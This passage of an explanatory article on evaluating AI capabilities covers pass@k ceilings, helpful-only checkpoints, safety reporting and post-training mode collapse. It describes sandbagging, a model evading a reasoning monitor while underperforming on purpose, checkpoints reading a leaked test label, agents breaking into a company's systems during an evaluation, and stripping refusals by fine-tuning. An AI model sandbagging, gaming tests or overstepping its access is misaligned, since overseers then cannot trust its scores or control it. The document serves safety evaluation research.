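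The evidence for a real gain is weak, though. The reinforcement-learning model solved five linked-search problems that the starting checkpoint failed, and failed one that the checkpoint solved. If training had made no difference, each of these six problems would have been equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time (an exact sign test). The questions with independent searches also split five to one. Pooling the two categories gives ten to two, with a probability of about 4%, but choosing to pool after seeing the results overstates the evidence. There was also only one main training run of each kind, and another run with the same settings might have gained and lost different problems.

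The comparison between the two kinds of training is firmer. Nine linked-search problems were solvable only by the reinforcement-learning model and one only by the SFT model, a split that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues found that the likely reason is the SFT model's narrower range of searches. In 64 attempts at a question, it produced only 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting checkpoint and 45 for the reinforcement-learning model. It had learned to copy a narrow set of expert searches and produced few alternatives when those failed. Some post-training can therefore lower the ceiling on the task it is meant to improve, although the SFT model's drop from 77 to 73 is too small to prove this on its own.

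Zhai and colleagues go too far when they say that the starting checkpoint could not solve the extra problems in any number of attempts. A checkpoint with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 64 times in a row about 53% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is more modest than this claim. Both the starting checkpoint and the reinforcement-learning model levelled off at two searches, so training hadn't taught the agent to search for longer. They conclude that training mostly increased the probability of strategies that the starting checkpoint already used occasionally and that tended to end in a right answer. If the ceiling means what a model can do with a stated number of attempts, training still raised it, because a strategy once too rare to appear in 64 attempts may now appear.

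### Learning to combine skills

As in the example of the two linked searches, a model might have every skill a task requires and still almost never combine them. Training could then add the missing combination. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring the component skills and their combination separately before any reinforcement learning begins. The tester first samples the model many times on the full task to see whether complete solutions ever appear, then checks each component skill in isolation, supplying any intermediate results it needs.

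If the model already produces complete solutions, Qu expects reinforcement learning mainly to make them more frequent. If it has the component skills but very rarely produces a complete solution, training would have to teach it to combine them. A model that lacks the component skills probably needs examples or further pretraining first. The boundaries between these cases depend on how many samples the tester can draw and whether the tester has correctly guessed which skills the task needs, since a model could fail every component test and still do the task in a way nobody anticipated.

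Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that illustrates the second case. They taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the composition f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute the composition, and the skill carried over to new settings. Testing only the component skills would not have directly shown how well the trained model could combine them.

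Having the component skills isn't always enough for reinforcement learning to help. In Qu's own experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints could reliably perform every component but didn't improve at all under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. Reinforcement learning produced large gains after a modest amount of supervised training on combined tasks, enough for complete solutions to appear occasionally.

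*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reaches a compatible result using invented biographies, so the model could not already have known the facts from pretraining. The combined task required the model to use a fact recalled from training together with new information in the prompt. Models that learned the combined task directly from examples scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning did much better on new ones, provided that supervised training had first taught the two skills separately. The two studies are consistent if the model needs the separate skills and must also produce some complete solutions by chance before reinforcement learning can reward them.

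Other experiments suggest that models learn to combine skills through practice on combined tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) started from a setup that trained a model on three-step problems covering a set of simple transformations, then removed a third of the transformations from the reinforcement-learning stage and restored them in different forms. Restoring them as isolated exercises didn't teach the model to use them in new combinations, but restoring them inside multi-step problems recovered much of the lost performance. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number at a given place in a list, often improved those operations but didn't reliably help with tasks that combined them.

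*Composition-RL* (2026) reports larger gains from joining existing problems with checkable answers into longer ones. After training that included two-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average success rates over eight samples, so the gains could come from greater reliability alone. If all three parts were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate on each part from 74% to 89% would explain the smaller model's whole gain. This is good evidence that training on combined problems makes a model better at longer ones, but it doesn't show that the model can solve any problem that was previously impossible for it.

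Most of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks, so they don't show how much a leading developer's post-training adds. But they suggest that an evaluator should find out what the post-training contained before relying on the model's score. A checkpoint trained heavily on software has probably practiced combining the skills that software needs, but it may never have practiced combining knowledge of chemistry with planning a laboratory procedure. A low score on that task could then reflect a lack of practice that a fairly small amount of further training would fix.

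## The case for training a checkpoint for the test and reporting several

A base model may rarely show an ability that it has, and a deployed model may decline to use it. The third position is that evaluators should therefore train another checkpoint to do whatever they ask as well as it can, and report its scores alongside the deployed model's.

A checkpoint trained for the test gives testers an advantage over ordinary users, which they need because a small team working for a few weeks before a release will try far fewer prompts than the public will try afterwards. If the team has only the same checkpoint as the public, its failure to get a dangerous answer is weak evidence that nobody else will get one. The test checkpoint also reasonably approximates what an attacker could build from stolen or public weights.

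### Helpful-only and task-specific checkpoints

A helpful-only model, which has not learned to refuse, can be used for many tests, from virology to phishing, and the tester only has to write the prompts and supply the tools. A task-specific checkpoint has had further training on the ability being tested. To make one for virology, a developer would collect laboratory problems with good answers, or with some way to grade answers, then fine-tune the model on some of them and test it on the rest.

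A helpful-only model and a task-specific checkpoint can give different ceilings, because only the task-specific checkpoint has been trained to combine the skills the task needs. The helpful-only model will attempt a virology question that the deployed model refuses, but it may answer badly even if it has each of the necessary skills.

A developer can make a helpful-only model by repeating post-training without the refusal data, which takes a lot of work, or by training the refusals out of the finished model, which takes much less. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, used the second method in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They fine-tuned five of Meta's Llama 3 models on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers, then tested them on chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Some questions were multiple-choice,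 and 39 were open-ended requests of the kind models tend to refuse.

| Model | Open-ended refusals, before and after | Open-ended accuracy, before and after | Multiple-choice accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74%, 8% | 15%, 5% | 22%, 23% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84%, 3% | 18%, 8% | 28%, 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80%, 8% | 18%, 15% | 54%, 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46%, 8% | 15%, 15% | 64%, 64% |
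| Llama 3.3 70B | 64%, 21% | 15%, 23% | 66%, 66% |

The fine-tuning removed most of the refusals and left multiple-choice knowledge almost unchanged. But open-ended accuracy rose for only one of the five models, when it should have risen more widely if refusals had been the only obstacle. The FAR.AI team puts little trust in the open-ended scores because the automatic grader was inconsistent. It marked the 3-billion-parameter model as refusing 84% of the requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. The sample is also so small that the 8-billion-parameter model's drop from 18% to 15% amounts to about one answer. The 55 training examples may also have taught the smaller models to comply without teaching them to answer carefully. Whichever explanation is right, a low refusal rate doesn't establish that a checkpoint is performing as well as it can.

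### When a low score is reassuring

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants an upper bound on what the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what must be true before a low score can serve as that bound. The paper starts from a measure of harm in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer builds a similar or easier task, gets the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates to the real setting.

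A developer's testers partly stand in for people who would misuse the model, and they mostly need to match those people in labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors can plausibly match lone terrorists, but no team can match everyone who will work on a public model after its release and keep finding better ways to prompt and train it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to a worrying result, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

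The rest of the work is to make sure that the model isn't doing worse in the test than it might in use. Redwood Research describes how a developer could argue this for a helpful-only model that testers merely prompt:

1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform. It might be sandbagging, that is, doing badly on purpose. It might have kept an aversion to harmful tasks in spite of its training. Or it might be imitating people. If a tester asks it to fool a probe, a tool that reads its internal activity, it may write what a person would write in reply instead of working out how to do it.
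2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these behaviours. This is plausible for any behaviour that shows up across many tasks. Aversion to harm is probably widespread, so mixing a few dangerous tasks into the training should be enough to remove it.
3. Whatever remains is unlikely. A sandbagging model might hold back only on the few tests that matter most, and general training in helpfulness might never touch those, so the developer needs separate evidence that the model isn't doing this.

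For the third premise, the developer can look for scores that fall below the trend set by earlier models, or for failures on easy problems by a model that solves hard ones. A model that sandbags on a few tasks leaves an odd gap in its abilities, and one that sandbags on many has to withstand all the ordinary training meant to make it better at them. These constraints are weaker for unfamiliar abilities. Nobody knows how good a model should be at fooling a probe, for example, so a low score wouldn't look odd.

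Redwood Research also relied on evidence that models could barely work out that they should sandbag, and that evidence is now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI told its new flagship model to underperform on WMDP and avoid detection. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence of ability, not inclination. Still, the developer of a model like this can no longer argue that it is unable to sandbag.

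The argument for fine-tuning on the ability itself has different premises: a model that would hold back in the test also holds back on some of the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Redwood Research is fairly optimistic about the last premise. A model that sandbags has to follow some line of reasoning that leads it to do badly. If dropping that reasoning improves its training score, a few examples may be enough to remove it, just as a few examples remove refusals. A very capable model might interfere with its own training, but that is speculative, and the argument can fail in more ordinary ways.

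### Where the argument fails

Training can't correct behaviour that never occurs in training, and dangerous tasks are scarce. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer has ten such tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. The model holds back on only one task, which is about colluding with other AI systems. Half the time, that task will be in the test set, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the model can't collude. Adding tasks helps only slowly. If a model holds back on 2% of the tasks a developer might write, five training tasks have a 90% chance of including none of those (0.98^5), and a hundred still have a 13% chance. Even when the training does include one, underperformance this rare hardly affects the average score, so there is little pressure to remove it.

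Training on tasks that closely resemble the test creates the opposite problem, because the model may learn something it couldn't do before. Redwood Research gives the example of behaving harmfully only when the prompt contains the date 2024, which a developer could probably teach to GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019. A good score after such training isn't evidence that the model already had the skill. A developer can check for this by giving a much weaker model the same training. If the weaker model improves just as much, the training data probably supplied the skill.

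The training signal can also be too poor to bring out the model's best work. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can penalise underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could do. Reinforcement learning with human graders has a similar weakness, because a grader who can't tell excellent work from adequate work will reward both equally. Developers can partly compensate by spending more effort than the model does, for example by having a person take a week to check something that an agent produced in five minutes. This won't help much with abilities in which models already surpass people. One of Redwood Research's examples is recognising who runs an anonymous account from their writing style. Users of GPT-4's base version reported the same ability, and a human grader in a hurry might dismiss a correct identification as a guess.

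A model's best strategy may also be one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to imitate the humans would lose that habit and might do worse as a result. Training on worked examples similarly narrowed the range of searches that Zhai and colleagues' agent tried. Reinforcement learning lets a model discover its own methods, but there can be too many possible strategies to explore, and a sandbagging model could avoid trying the good ones. If testers can think of a strategy, they can suggest it and check that the model carries it out competently.

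Imitation can also fail because a language model can often distinguish its own text from someone else's by comparing each word with what it would have written. A sandbagging model could therefore predict human demonstrations faithfully during training and still do badly when it writes its own answers in the test. Fabien Roger, whom Redwood Research quotes on this point, proposes mixing human and model text at irregular intervals so that the model can't distinguish between them.

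A task-specific score can still be useful despite these problems, but they limit how much a low score can rule out, especially for abilities that few people have or that nobody knows how to grade. Fine-tuning suits software exploits better than persuasion or collusion, because a program can check whether an exploit works regardless of how the model found it.

### Reporting results before and after safety training

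The FAR.AI researchers want companies to publish results for two versions of each model. One is the version that users get, with its refusals and any filters around it. The other is what they call a pre-mitigation model, which refuses nothing and is ideally as capable as the developer can make it. If no such checkpoint exists, the company would have to make a helpful-only model. The two results together would guide decisions about release:

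| | Deployed version reliably refuses dangerous requests | Deployed version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found before mitigation** | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found before mitigation** | May be safe to offer online with restrictions; the developer should guard the weights and not publish them | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

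To illustrate this, the FAR.AI team tested four prominent models of the time. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice WMDP chemistry questions, which the released models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

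| Model | Approximate accuracy on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

If accuracy above 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might be safe to offer online, and the other two might be safe even as open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four might be acceptable, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a concern for its successors. Testing only for knowledge would have put o1 and GPT-4o in the same group.

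The case study shows how the decisions would work, but it isn't a real comparison of a model before and after safety training. The method depends on finding questions that reveal dangerous knowledge without sounding dangerous, which is possible for multiple-choice chemistry but much harder for a request to plan and carry out an attack. The 60% and 80% limits are only illustrative. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points, though GPT-4o's lead in compliance over the other models is too large to be due to chance.

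Critics could reply that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the unrestricted model can't do anything dangerous, it doesn't matter whether the deployed one refuses. The FAR.AI team answers that the deployed model's result helps with planning, since refusals that are unnecessary for this model may be essential for the next. A stronger reason to report both results is that refusals alone can't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one that behaves well.

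For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports that the finished model kept refusing to run online influence campaigns. The refusals don't show how well it could run them. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version, which was still well below the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself.

### What developers test now

In the FAR.AI team's survey of company reports, only OpenAI's o1 report gave detailed results for both versions. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused, and Google reported dangerous-capability results only for the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta published one sentence about its weapons testing for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not report any such evaluations in detail. Outside testers worked mostly with the deployed versions.

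Task-specific checkpoints were even rarer. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee criticises companies for underestimating risk by not testing these versions. He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing them, and there was little public evidence that it was doing so. A commenter who had worked on early plans for such tests in 2022 recalled warning that they would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at release, because users keep building better tools around it. That is true, but according to the reply, companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't appear to test those either.

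Practice in 2026 varies by company and by risk. Anthropic tests the final version of Opus 5 with its safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. For catastrophic risks, it generally tests several snapshots during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, quotes the company's account of a check for sandbagging. Anthropic checked 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only one, and found no explicit sandbagging.

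For Astra, OpenAI used different checkpoints for different levels of biological risk. To find out whether the model could help a novice make a known weapon, it tested a version that sometimes refused and counted each refusal as a correct answer, which in one test raised the score from 63% to 90% and took it past the 80% threshold. To find out whether the model could help an expert design something new, it added results from a helpful-only version:

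| Task | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on one, as would be expected if Astra seldom refused these tasks and the rest was noise. Since neither version always scored higher, there is a reason to test both and keep the higher score, as OpenAI did on the first task. Testing extra checkpoints also helped expose a flaw in the protein-binding task. Some interim checkpoints worked out how many proteins in each set would bind by reading a label left in the test environment. The label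 was one of the flaws that led OpenAI to retire the task.

OpenAI doesn't describe any of the checkpoints behind these scores as fine-tuned for the task. It lists prompting and scaffolding among its methods and warns that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability. It doesn't say which checkpoint it used for its cybersecurity and self-improvement tests, and it gives no scores for Astra's base model on any of the three risks.

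Outside testers now sometimes get more than the public version of a model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards. Its headline virology score, 57.8%, comes from the pre-release version and excludes the questions that the model refused. Its test of whether an agent can rebuild published biological AI models used the helpful-only version, which reached 83% of the published performance. Readers who compare such results across models need to know which checkpoint produced each one. SecureBio also compared another pre-release model with two models that had refused between 35% and 90% of some datasets, so those two models' corrected scores depend on the remaining questions. Time also limits testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether Astra could evade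 monitoring but didn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

The clearest published example of task-specific testing is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting checkpoints still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss added at most slightly to what other open models could already do. This is the right test to run before releasing an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can attempt the same training.

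Regulators have begun to ask for some of this. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the FAR.AI team quotes, would have had developers compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards. The final Code, published in July 2025, asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could realistically manage, and names fine-tuning as one method. Companies judge for themselves what a realistic misuser could do, and that judgement largely determines how strong their elicitation must be. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but it did not explicitly require results for both versions.

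### Costs and objections

Developers can pay to train a helpful-only model once and use it for many tests. Task-specific training needs a new set of problems for each ability, with expert answers or a reliable grader, and experts in dangerous subjects are few and expensive. Developers can save money by starting with an easier test. If a model fails the easier test by a wide margin, there is little point in training a special checkpoint for the harder one. The margin has to allow for what training might add, though. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on another of OpenAI's tests of expert-level biology, which involves predicting whether altered viral shells will package DNA. Fine-tuning might close a gap that small, so it is worth paying for before concluding that the model falls short.

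Another objection is that training a checkpoint for the test creates the kind of dangerous model the test is meant to guard against. A helpful-only checkpoint will assist whoever steals it, and the FAR.AI team accepts that making one outside the normal training process adds to a company's security risks. The added danger is probably modest, because a thief who took the release weights could train the refusals out cheaply. The theft of a checkpoint that has had months of expert training in weapons design would be much more serious. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the checkpoint away from the internet, limiting who may use it and deleting it after the test.

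Testing a model that has tools can do harm. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI has since tightened its controls on training and evaluation, and it encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors all their tool use. A checkpoint trained to attack networks as well as it can needs at least this much protection.

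The last objection is that the test checkpoint isn't the model that gets released. Extra training may give it skills that the release lacks, or damage skills that the release has, as may have happened with the smallest Llama models. How much this matters depends on who might misuse the model. A customer who can only send prompts to a closed model can't fine-tune it, so the task-specific score overstates what that customer could do. People who steal the weights or use an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so the task-specific score is the relevant one for them, and it may be too low if they have more time or better data than the evaluator had. Customers of a company that sells fine-tuning as a service fall in between, because the company screens their training data, but researchers have repeatedly found ways past the screening.

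## How post-training narrows a model's outputs

Suppose a base model answers a geometry problem 16 times. Four answers are right and use algebra, four are right and use a geometric construction, and eight are wrong. After post-training, all 16 answers are right and use algebra. The answers are now much more alike, partly because the errors are gone, which doesn't lower the capability ceiling. But the construction is gone too, and the model may need one for another problem that algebra can't solve. Narrowing lowers the ceiling only if it removes ways of solving problems, and a simple measure of how similar the answers are doesn't show whether post-training removed those or only errors.

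### Early observations of mode collapse

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few typical answers. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) is an early description of it in language models. It compared davinci, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, the instruction-trained model replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly preferred 97, while the base model spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The training probably did not reward 97 specifically.

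The post at first wrongly attributed text-davinci-002's narrow outputs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences between answers and then trains the language model to score well on it. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given top marks. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-002 had collapsed more than a model trained with RLHF, and that RLHF models' outputs were sometimes more varied than those of base models. Imitating good answers can evidently narrow a model's outputs without reinforcement learning.

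RLHF can also narrow a model's outputs. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2024 paper by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts. A model that has lost variety between prompts may use the same approach on problems that need different ones.

### How reward training changes the mix of strategies

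Reward training raises the average reward of a model's answers. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best trade-off between the two:

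new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the reward is in the exponent, small differences in it can have large effects. For example, if two answers start out equally likely, β is 20 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher, that answer ends up with 88% of the probability. In RLHF, the difference in reward may have little to do with correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias" in human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text to unusual text of the same quality. Training would greatly strengthen even a mild preference of this kind.

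The same formula can produce a pass@k crossover. Suppose 80% of tasks can be solved only with strategy A and the other 20% only with strategy B, and the right strategy works on half of attempts. The starting checkpoint uses A on 60% of its attempts and B on 40%, whatever the task, so each attempt has a 0.3 chance of solving an A task and a 0.2 chance of solving a B task.

Averaged over all tasks, A earns a reward of 0.4 and B earns 0.1. With β at about 11.6, the formula changes the mix from 60/40 to 98/2. The success rate rises to 0.49 on A tasks and falls to 0.01 on B tasks:

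| Attempts per task (k) | pass@k with the 60/40 mix | pass@k with the 98/2 mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.394 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| 16 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The trained model leads for up to four attempts and trails from five on. It can still use B, and with 256 attempts it nearly catches up. But with β at 20, B's share would drop below 0.2%, and 64 attempts at a B task would succeed only about 5% of the time. An evaluator who stopped at 64 could easily conclude that the model can't do those tasks.

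The penalty protects B only weakly because it averages over the trained model's own outputs, which by then rarely include B. The divergence is 0.42 when B is cut to 2% and only 0.51 when B is removed altogether. This weak protection may be why adding such a penalty did not preserve the starting checkpoint's range in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

The loss in this example comes from using one mix for every task. If the model could adjust its mix for each problem, training would favour B on the B tasks and both success rates would rise. Likewise, if two correct answers to a single problem earn the same reward, exact reward training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and only the wrong answers become rarer. The loss of correct methods must therefore have another cause, such as strategies shared across problems, rewards that differ between correct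 answers, or training on too few samples.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalises the example with A and B. This single-author preprint from October proves theorems about a mathematical model of RLVR, not any particular language model. The mathematical model has a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each prompt. Training can change only how often each strategy is used, and the same mix applies to every prompt.

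The main theorem is that if each strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can, any change in the mix of strategies that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. This is because the strategies' shares add up to one, so if one gains share, another loses it, and the model succeeds less often on the prompts that only the losing strategy can solve.

According to Liu, such a loss is unavoidable exactly when some weighting of the prompts, with every weight above zero, gives all the strategies the same score. The earlier example meets this condition because, when A tasks and B tasks count equally, A and B each score 0.25, and so does every mix of them. A change that helped on some tasks and hurt on none would raise this score, so no such change exists.

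The theorem fails when a strategy that is good at everything can replace the specialists. In one of Liu's counterexamples, each of three strategies is the best at one of three problems:

| Problem | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Y | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model that uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the other 40% solves problems X, Y and Z at rates of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50. If it switches entirely to strategy 3, the rates become 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00. None of the rates falls, even though strategies 1 and 2 were each the best strategy for at least one problem.

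A loss on some prompt doesn't always produce a crossover either. At large k, both checkpoints solve the easier problems, so the comparison depends on the hardest ones. Liu proves that a crossover must occur if, in addition, the starting checkpoint's hardest prompts can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below that checkpoint's pass@1. B tasks meet this condition because only B solves them, and its average success is 0.1, compared with a pass@1 of 0.28. If a strategy that training favours can also solve the hardest prompts, the loss may be on easier ones, and the curves need not cross. In Liu's simulations, a crossover appeared in all 400 cases that met the condition and in none of the 400 that didn't.

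Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can solve, but this follows from Liu's assumption that the set of strategies is fixed. The result therefore has no bearing on whether training can teach a model to combine skills in new ways. Liu's analysis does show that a crossover can occur without damage to any individual skill, because shifting the model towards the strategies that work most often is enough to cause one.

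Real language models can partly recognise what a problem calls for, so they fall somewhere between using one mix for all problems and a separate mix for each. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that looks much like A and B. The Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. At first, ordinary language had the higher success rate on the training problems, and code had the higher success rate on the Minerva benchmark. During RLVR, the model gradually stopped using code, including on Minerva. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Minerva pass@1 rose from 16.8% to 24.0% and pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

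The switch away from code is a plausible cause of that fall, although other things also changed during training. The researchers then trained the model only on problems that its most likely answer got wrong, with a different penalty that grows when the model forgets its earlier outputs. This model scored 23.1% on Minerva at pass@1 and 68.8% at pass@256, keeping most of the one-attempt gain and recovering over half of what the ordinary run had lost at 256 attempts. The range a model loses therefore depends partly on the problems it is trained on, which an evaluator can't tell from the name of the training method.

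### Rare solutions in small training groups

The exponential formula assumes that training covers every possible answer in proportion to its probability, but in practice training samples only a few. Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that following the formula exactly would help with rare solutions. With β = 5, for example, the formula raises a 1% success rate to 60%.

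In training like the Olmo team's, a group of answers that are all wrong teaches the model nothing. With groups of eight, this happens often when correct answers are rare:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% |

At a success rate of 0.01, only about one group in thirteen contains a correct answer to reward. Groups would need 69 samples for a better than even chance of containing one. Until a correct answer appears, any damage to the rare solution has to come from updates on other problems.

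Chance also affects the choice between two correct methods. Nguyen and colleagues note that an answer's expected reinforcement is proportional to how often the model already produces it. A method that appears in half of the samples is therefore reinforced much more than one that appears in a hundredth, even if both are always right. Training from samples thus tends to favour the more common method, whereas the formula would have preserved the ratio between the two.

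These arguments apply to solutions that are rare but still feasible to sample. If a model would need a billion attempts to solve a problem, an evaluator would not find the solution by sampling anyway, so losing it in training makes no practical difference.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The published Olmo 3 checkpoints show where the narrowing happens. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (University of Sheffield, April 2026) tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model. These were the base model, three stages of Think (the reasoning model), three stages of Instruct (which answers without a long chain of reasoning) and six versions of RL-Zero (trained with RLVR directly from the base model). The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, following instructions, stories and contested values.

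The team drew 16 answers to each prompt from every checkpoint at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure of diversity turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs of answers. For Think, they removed the written reasoning first and compared only the final answers. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

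| Model | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost nearly all of the diversity it would lose during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The example answers it was trained on came from only two models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, so it learned to imitate a fairly narrow range of text. RLVR, which gets most of the blame for narrowing in the debate about pass@k, slightly increased Think's diversity. There may have been little diversity left for it to remove.

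The Instruct row obscures a partial recovery in diversity during fine-tuning. Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's diversity, and raised that to 62%. The new examples came from a broader set of sources, including several versions of GPT, and left out the long reasoning. The Sheffield team attributes the recovery mainly to the broader data. That seems likely, but the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, and further training on almost anything might have restored some diversity to a collapsed model. Either way, the loss was partly reversible, though preference training then removed much of what Instruct had regained.

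DPO sometimes narrows a model's outputs more than SFT does. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes models trained to reproduce people's answers to the World Values Survey. DPO sharply reduced the spread of the models' answers, while SFT and reinforcement learning on the same respondents barely changed it. An evaluator therefore can't tell how much a checkpoint has narrowed from its list of training stages alone.

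Olmo's outputs narrowed in meaning but not in wording. On a story-writing task, the diversity of Think's vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester skimming 16 stories might think them varied and miss that their plots were much the same. The trained models' stories also beat the base model's on quality in over 97% of comparisons judged by another model.

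To test whether writing out the reasoning was narrowing the answers, the Sheffield team made the Think checkpoints skip it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K's school word problems and by 32 on HumanEval's programming problems, but the answers became hardly any more varied, with small increases on stories and instruction following. The narrowing must therefore lie mostly in the weights, and making a reasoning model skip its reasoning won't undo it, though other prompts might. The team compared only final answers, so the Think checkpoints could still be reaching the same answer in several ways.

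### How much of the lost variety was errors

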